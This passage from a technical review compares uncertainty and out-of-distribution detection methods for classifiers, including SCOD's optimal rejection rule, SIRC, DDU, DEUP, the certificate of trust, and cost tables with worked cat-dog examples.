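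The comparison covered five model-based methods and no explicit one-class detector. But one of the five, a Gaussian process on the network's compressed representation of the flow, behaves much like a one-class score because its variance does not depend on the training outputs once the kernel is fixed.

The deep ensemble of six networks was a strong baseline. After tuning, the Gaussian process and the evidential network also showed promise at detecting OOD inputs and ran faster. But Ebert and colleagues chose the Gaussian process's kernel by how well it separated the OOD test data from the ID data, so the Gaussian process's results show how well it can do when an engineer knows the shifts in advance.

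Even after this tuning, the Gaussian process was more uncertain about the flow between plates than about random numbers, although Ebert and colleagues consider random numbers the most severe shift. The plate flow lay further from the training data in the compressed representation than the random numbers did.

The settings of two other methods probably put them at a disadvantage. Monte Carlo dropout used a rate of 0.001, so each pass switched off about one unit in a thousand and the passes were almost identical. The Laplace approximation covered at most 30 weights. Poor results under these settings would be weak evidence against either method in general.

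### Training runs and forward passes

Most one-class scores add little to the cost of a classifier that already exists. The table shows what the methods needed in these tests.

| Method | Training runs | Forward passes per input |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, energy | 1 | 1 |
| Certificates | 1, plus a linear layer | 1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1 | 1, plus a search through stored features |
| DDU | 1, plus one Gaussian per class | 1 |
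| Evidential network | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 20 (Ray) to 100 (Hofman and colleagues) |
| Bayesian network | 1 | 100 (Hofman and colleagues) to 500 (Raina and Schmah) |
| Deep ensemble | 5 (Ray) to 10 (Hofman and colleagues) | Same as the number of training runs |

The number of passes can overstate how much computation dropout requires. Ray placed the dropout layer just before the output layer, so a program can compute the features once and repeat only the last step 20 times. Networks with dropout in earlier layers have to repeat much more of the calculation.

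Nearest-neighbour methods need memory instead. Storing 512 features for each of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images takes about 92 megabytes at four bytes per number, and storing 2,048 features for each of 1.28 million ImageNet images takes about 10.5 gigabytes. Mahalanobis distance needs only the class means and a covariance matrix, which take up about 1 megabyte for CIFAR-10.

In Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a single model took about 3 hours to train on one graphics processor, and ensemble-based methods took about 25 hours. On CIFAR-10, the times were about 30 minutes and 5 hours. With roughly eight times the training time on ImageNet, the ensemble's mutual information raised the far-OOD AUROC from 0.779 to 0.820, while temperature scaling reached 0.803 with one network. On near-OOD images, the ensemble had no advantage over temperature scaling unless it used the credal score. The extra computation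 is easier to justify if an engineer also wants the ensemble for its more accurate predictions, because measuring its disagreement then requires no further training or forward passes.

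## Using a one-class score and a model-uncertainty estimate together

A score is useful only if it changes how the input is handled. For each picture, an engineer can let the cat-dog classifier answer, make it abstain, ask annotators to label similar pictures, or refer the picture to a person. The right action depends on why the prediction might be wrong. More labels would help the classifier with a hairless cat but not with an animal seen from behind, so it should abstain on the latter. A picture of an aeroplane should be referred to a person because neither "cat" nor "dog" is correct.

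The choice between answering and withholding an answer is simpler than the choice among all four actions, and it has an exact solution.

### Three groups of inputs

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, divide inputs into ID inputs that the classifier labels correctly, ID inputs that it labels wrongly, and OOD inputs. An OOD detector is designed to separate the OOD inputs from both ID groups. If the goal is only to avoid bad answers, the system should instead separate the correctly labelled inputs from the other two groups. Confusing a misclassified ID input with an OOD input then does no harm, since the system should reject both. For the same reason, it does not need to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

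The table gives AUROC in per cent for ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The last column is an average over nine OOD datasets.

| Score | Wrong against correct ID predictions | OOD images against correct ID predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 90.41 | 91.00 |
| Softmax entropy | 90.07 | 91.81 |
| Energy | 82.05 | 92.06 |
| Residual | 47.59 | 58.45 |

Energy is slightly better than the softmax scores at detecting OOD images but much worse at finding the network's mistakes. The residual is the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data. It equals the square root of the certificate score under squared error, apart from a difference in how the features are centred. Its AUROC of 47.59% shows that it is almost useless for telling which familiar images the network gets wrong, as expected of a score that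 is flat across the training data.

The residual is still useful as a second score. Xia and Bouganis multiply the softmax entropy by $1+e^{d-3}$, where $d$ is the number of standard deviations by which the residual exceeds its ID average. The factor is 1.05 for an average ID image, 2 at three standard deviations and 21 at six. This method, called SIRC, raised the AUROC for OOD images from 91.81% to 93.36% and lowered performance at detecting misclassifications by less than 0.2 points. But if the network assigns almost all its probability to one class for an OOD image, the entropy is almost zero, and the product stays near zero even when the residual is large.

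### The best rule for rejecting inputs

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, show that the best rule adds two quantities. Let $r(x)$ be the classifier's expected loss at $x$, which is the aleatoric part plus the regret, and let $g(x) = p_{ood}(x)/p_{id}(x)$ be the density ratio. The engineer requires the system to accept at least a share $t$ of ID inputs, and chooses a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for the harm from OOD inputs. The aim is to minimise

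$$(1-\alpha)\times(\text{average loss on accepted ID inputs}) + \alpha\times(\text{share of OOD inputs accepted})$$

The best rule rejects the inputs with the highest values of

$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha\,t}{1-\alpha}\,g(x)$$

To see why, suppose the system accepts exactly the share $t$. Accepting $x$ adds $(1-\alpha)\,p_{id}(x)\,r(x)/t + \alpha\,p_{ood}(x)$ to the total cost and $p_{id}(x)$ to the accepted share. To reach $t$ at the lowest total cost, the system should accept the inputs with the lowest ratio of added cost to added share. This ratio is $(1-\alpha)\,r(x)/t + \alpha\,g(x)$, which ranks inputs exactly as $s(x)$ does.

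In the earlier example with foxes and wolves, the density ratio was 50 for fox-like pictures, 5 for wolf-like ones, 0.11 for typical cats and dogs, and 0 for hairless ones. Suppose the classifier mislabels 40% of hairless animals and 5% of the typical and wolf-like ones. The system would reject hairless pictures last if it used only the ratio, and first if it used only the expected error. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $t = 0.9$, the combined scores are 0.40 for hairless, 0.15 for typical and 4.55 for wolf-like pictures, so the system rejects wolf-like pictures before hairless ones. If $\alpha$ falls below about 0.07, mistakes on known animals count for enough that the system rejects hairless pictures before wolf-like ones.

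*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) had already proved that a sum of this form is optimal for a closely related problem. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a version with explicit costs. If $c_{in}$ is the cost of rejecting an ID input and $c_{out}$ the cost of accepting an OOD one, the system should abstain when

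$$(1-c_{in}-c_{out})\,\left(1-\max_y p(y|x)\right) + c_{out}\,g(x) > c_{in}$$

The first term of the sum is also equivalent to a likelihood ratio. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) shows that, when there are no OOD inputs, the best score is the density of correctly classified inputs divided by the density of misclassified ones. Ranking inputs by this ratio is equivalent to ranking them by the probability of an error.

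### What the rule assumes

The rule holds for any ID classifier, including a poor one, and it does not depend on how often OOD inputs occur in use. It assumes that accepting any OOD input is equally bad, whether the input shows a fox or an aeroplane, and it requires the true $r(x)$ and $g(x)$.

The density ratio is the harder of the two to obtain. Franc and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from ID data can come close to the best rule for every possible pair of distributions. This is because the same ID data, such as a set of cat and dog photographs, is compatible with many OOD distributions, and each requires rejecting different inputs. A one-class score avoids this problem only by assuming something about the OOD inputs, such as that they are spread evenly.

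Their own method, POSCOD, uses unlabelled images collected while the classifier is in use, some of which are OOD. It trains a second classifier to tell these images from the training images, then uses that classifier's odds to estimate $g(x)$, correcting for the ID images in the unlabelled set. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with half of the unlabelled images OOD. Each number is the area under the curve of total cost against $t$, in per cent, so lower is better.

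| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 |
| POSCOD's density ratio alone | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 | 13.19 |
| SIRC with these two scores | 14.27 | 12.67 | 8.02 | 10.50 |
| Sum of these two scores | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 |
| Best listed combination without OOD examples | 16.99 | 12.96 | 6.76 | 6.95 |

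The sum cuts the cost to less than half that of either score alone on three of the four datasets, and nearly does so on NINCO. But the last row shows that this gain depends heavily on having seen OOD images. The best combination of existing scores barely improves on the softmax score on SSB-hard. It does much better on Textures, but a single existing detector, ASH, reached 7.03 there. POSCOD's training images also came from the same OOD datasets as its test images, so these results provide little evidence about a shift that the recordings do not contain.

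### Feature density and softmax entropy

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU; Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) uses two separate scores instead of a sum. One is the feature density, which appeared in several earlier comparisons, and the other is the softmax entropy. If the density is low, the engineer should not trust the prediction at all. If it is high, the entropy shows whether the picture is clear or ambiguous.

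The order matters because softmax entropy is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an ensemble's averaged prediction has the same entropy on two pictures, but the members disagree more on the first. The members' average entropy is then lower on the first picture, so at least one member must have lower entropy there. An engineer who had trained only that network would consider the first picture safer, even though the ensemble's disagreement indicates more epistemic uncertainty about it.

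DDU's Gaussians could also supply class probabilities, but Mukhoti and colleagues keep the softmax layer because the Gaussians that best fit the features do not generally predict the labels best. In a simulation with three classes and 4% label noise, the Gaussian model assigned no aleatoric uncertainty to a point that the noise had made ambiguous.

The density score can only work if unfamiliar inputs keep distinct features. DDU therefore tries to make the extractor $f$ satisfy

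$$K_L\,d(x_1,x_2) \leq d(f(x_1),f(x_2)) \leq K_U\,d(x_1,x_2)$$

The lower limit counters feature collapse, and the upper limit stops small changes in the input from moving the features far. DDU combines spectral normalisation with residual connections, in which a layer outputs its input plus a correction. If the correction stretches distances by a factor of at most 0.5, each layer multiplies any distance by between 0.5 and 1.5. Ten such layers guarantee only that distances change by a factor between 0.001 and 58, and there is no lower limit above zero if the corrections can stretch distances by a factor of 1 or more. Input distances are measured between pixel values, so a cat and a fox in the same pose may count as closer than two pictures of one cat in different light.

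The best evidence for keeping two scores comes from experiments on choosing which images to label. Mukhoti and colleagues built a pool of 1,000 ordinary handwritten digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, and used each method to repeatedly pick the five images with the highest score. Choosing by feature density gave 70% test accuracy with 240 labels. Accuracy never got above about 50% with softmax entropy, because it kept selecting ambiguous digits, whose labels are of little use in training. On a pool of ordinary digits, reaching 90% accuracy took 160 labels with density, 245 with entropy, and 155 with the mutual information of three networks, though the last required three times the training.

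DDU does not specify how to weigh its two scores against each other. The software toolkit of Hofman and colleagues does not combine them by default, so it uses softmax entropy alone to decide which predictions to withhold. Postels and colleagues used the density alone when they found that DDU ranked errors poorly on corrupted images. Each test used only one of the scores, so neither shows how well the two-step rule works.

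### Learning to predict the error

An engineer who has labelled examples can learn how to weigh the scores. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, train a second model to predict the loss of the first. DEUP stands for Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, and its estimate is

$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x)$$

where $e(x)$ is the predicted loss and $a(x)$ is an estimate of the aleatoric part. The difference estimates the regret, including the part that comes from using the wrong kind of model.

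With a fixed training set, the engineer runs the trained model on held-out labelled inputs, records the loss on each, and fits $e$ to those losses by minimizing squared error. Losses on the training inputs would be too low because the model was trained on their labels.

The aleatoric part is zero if the outcomes have no noise. If the engineer can measure the outcome several times at one input, the variance of those measurements estimates the aleatoric part. Otherwise, Lahlou and colleagues set $a(x)$ to zero, which makes $u(x)$ an estimate of total error. Noisy inputs then rank high on $u(x)$ even if more data would not help.

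DEUP can correct a posterior variance that is wrong because the model is wrong. In the earlier example with 100 narrow strips, a model with a single weight for all the strips had a posterior variance of about 0.001 everywhere, although its avoidable squared error on the strips was about 1. With a noise variance of 1, held-out squared errors would average about 2 on the strips and 1 elsewhere. Subtracting the noise variance leaves about 1 on the strips and 0 elsewhere, which matches the avoidable error.

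Density and model variance are useful inputs to an error predictor when the model keeps acquiring data. A large error at some input usually disappears once the model has trained on that input, so an error predictor given only $x$ soon goes out of date. Lahlou and colleagues therefore also give it the logarithms of the estimated density and of the model's variance at $x$, and a marker for whether $x$ is in the training set. They use each newly labelled input first to test the current model and then to train it, so they need no separate held-out set. In their experiments, $x$ alone was not enough, and adding it to the other quantities helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On the strips, $x$ would be essential, because the density and the variance are the same there as elsewhere.

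DEUP has the same central difficulty as detection, because its error predictor also has to extrapolate. Held-out cats and dogs give no example of the loss on an aeroplane, which is undefined anyway. The method suits shifts for which the engineer can obtain correct answers.

### Scoring the input and the prediction jointly

Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, propose a score for scientific models, such as networks that predict how a fluid will flow. Their "certificate" is unrelated to orthonormal certificates. It is the estimated log-density of the input together with the model's own prediction:

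$$\log p(x,\hat y) = \log p(x) + \log p(\hat y\,|\,x)$$

The first term on the right is an ordinary density score with the sign reversed. The second is low when the prediction is implausible for that input. A diffusion model trained on pairs of inputs and correct outputs estimates the sum. Its training doesn't involve the predictor, so the same diffusion model can check several predictors.

Suppose the true outcome at some input is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the prediction is off by 0.5. The second term is then 12.5 lower than for a perfect prediction, while a score that depends only on the input stays the same. The joint score can therefore detect an error in a familiar region, if the diffusion model does not make the same error. Noise in the outcome also lowers the joint score, so that even a perfect prediction scores 2.3 lower when the standard deviation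 is 1 instead of 0.1.

To set the threshold, Raonić and colleagues compute the certificate for 32 training samples and flag anything more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median. If the values were normally distributed, this would flag about 7% of ID inputs. With only four samples instead of 32, the rule flagged many more test inputs.

In one test, Raonić and colleagues used networks to predict the solutions of a wave equation from random starting fields, some rougher than any in the training data. Inputs with low certificates had larger errors for four different network architectures. The roughest fields were also the least familiar, so this correlation alone does not show that including the prediction helped. In separate tests on simple one-dimensional functions, they found that both terms were essential. They acknowledge that their formula linking the certificate to the size of the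 error is a heuristic, not a guarantee.

### Uncertainty about the detector itself

A detector that labels each pixel of a driving scene as known or unknown often mistakes rare known objects, such as bicycles, for unknown ones. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, address this with an evidential network. They paste foreign objects into training images and train a small classifier on the features of a fixed segmentation network to separate the pasted pixels from the rest. The classifier's odds estimate the density ratio between the two groups of pixels.

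The evidential part keeps the ratio close to 1 when there is little evidence for either class. The network outputs evidence $e_1$ for "unknown" and $e_0$ for "known", and the ratio is $(e_1+1)/(e_0+1)$. Evidence of 100 and 1 gives a ratio of 50.5, while evidence of 0.1 and 0.001 gives only 1.1, although $e_1/e_0$ is 100 in both cases. Pixels unlike anything in training should produce little evidence for either class, so their ratio should stay close to 1.

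Hölle and colleagues report an average false-positive rate of 2.5% on five driving benchmarks, the lowest among the methods they compared. They also report better results than with an ordinary classifier in the same role. The uncertainty is about the detector's answer, not the object's label. The earlier criticism still applies, because the training loss does not make the amount of evidence depend on the amount of data. The method also relies on real obstacles having features somewhat like those of the pasted objects.

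### Two thresholds on the three-feature example

In the earlier example with three features, the engineer can use the two scores to choose an action. Suppose the engineer refers any input with a certificate score above 0.02. For the remaining inputs, the engineer asks for labels if the posterior variance exceeds 0.05 and otherwise lets the model answer.

| Input | Certificate score | Posterior variance | Action |
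|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 0 | 0.001 | Answer |
| Mix | 0 | 0.023 | Answer |
| Hairless cat | 0 | 0.091 | Ask for labels |
| Aeroplane | 1 | 1 | Refer |

Ten more labelled hairless cats would lower the variance for hairless cats to 1/21, or 0.048, and the model would then answer for them too. No input in this example leads to abstention, because the noise is the same everywhere. In a problem with ambiguous pictures, the engineer would need a third threshold, on the aleatoric part of the uncertainty.

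Posterior variance alone would be enough here, because answering when it is below 0.05, asking for labels when it is between 0.05 and 0.5, and referring when it is above 0.5 gives the same four actions. A second score is worth adding only if the variance fails in a way that the second score does not.

One such failure is overlap. The unseen animal described earlier, which looks mostly like a tabby, has a variance of 0.041. This is lower than the hairless cat's, so the model would answer based on variance alone. The animal's certificate score of 0.04 would send it to a person instead.

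The variance may also be a bad approximation. In an ensemble trained with weight decay, the members may all ignore the third feature and so agree about the aeroplane, which makes the variance zero while the certificate score is still 1. Both scores would fail under feature collapse.

A one-class score doesn't help when the model's assumptions are wrong, for instance if the true outcome for the mix is far from the average of the two cats' outcomes. Only labelled errors can reveal this, which is the reason to use a method like DEUP.

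An engineer can test for these failures before adding a second score. The test uses held-out inputs that the variance would accept, along with any available examples of the expected shift. The second score should rank inputs that are unfamiliar or that the model gets wrong above the others. If it doesn't, the extra threshold only adds false alarms, since two thresholds that each flag 5% of ID inputs can together flag up to 10%.
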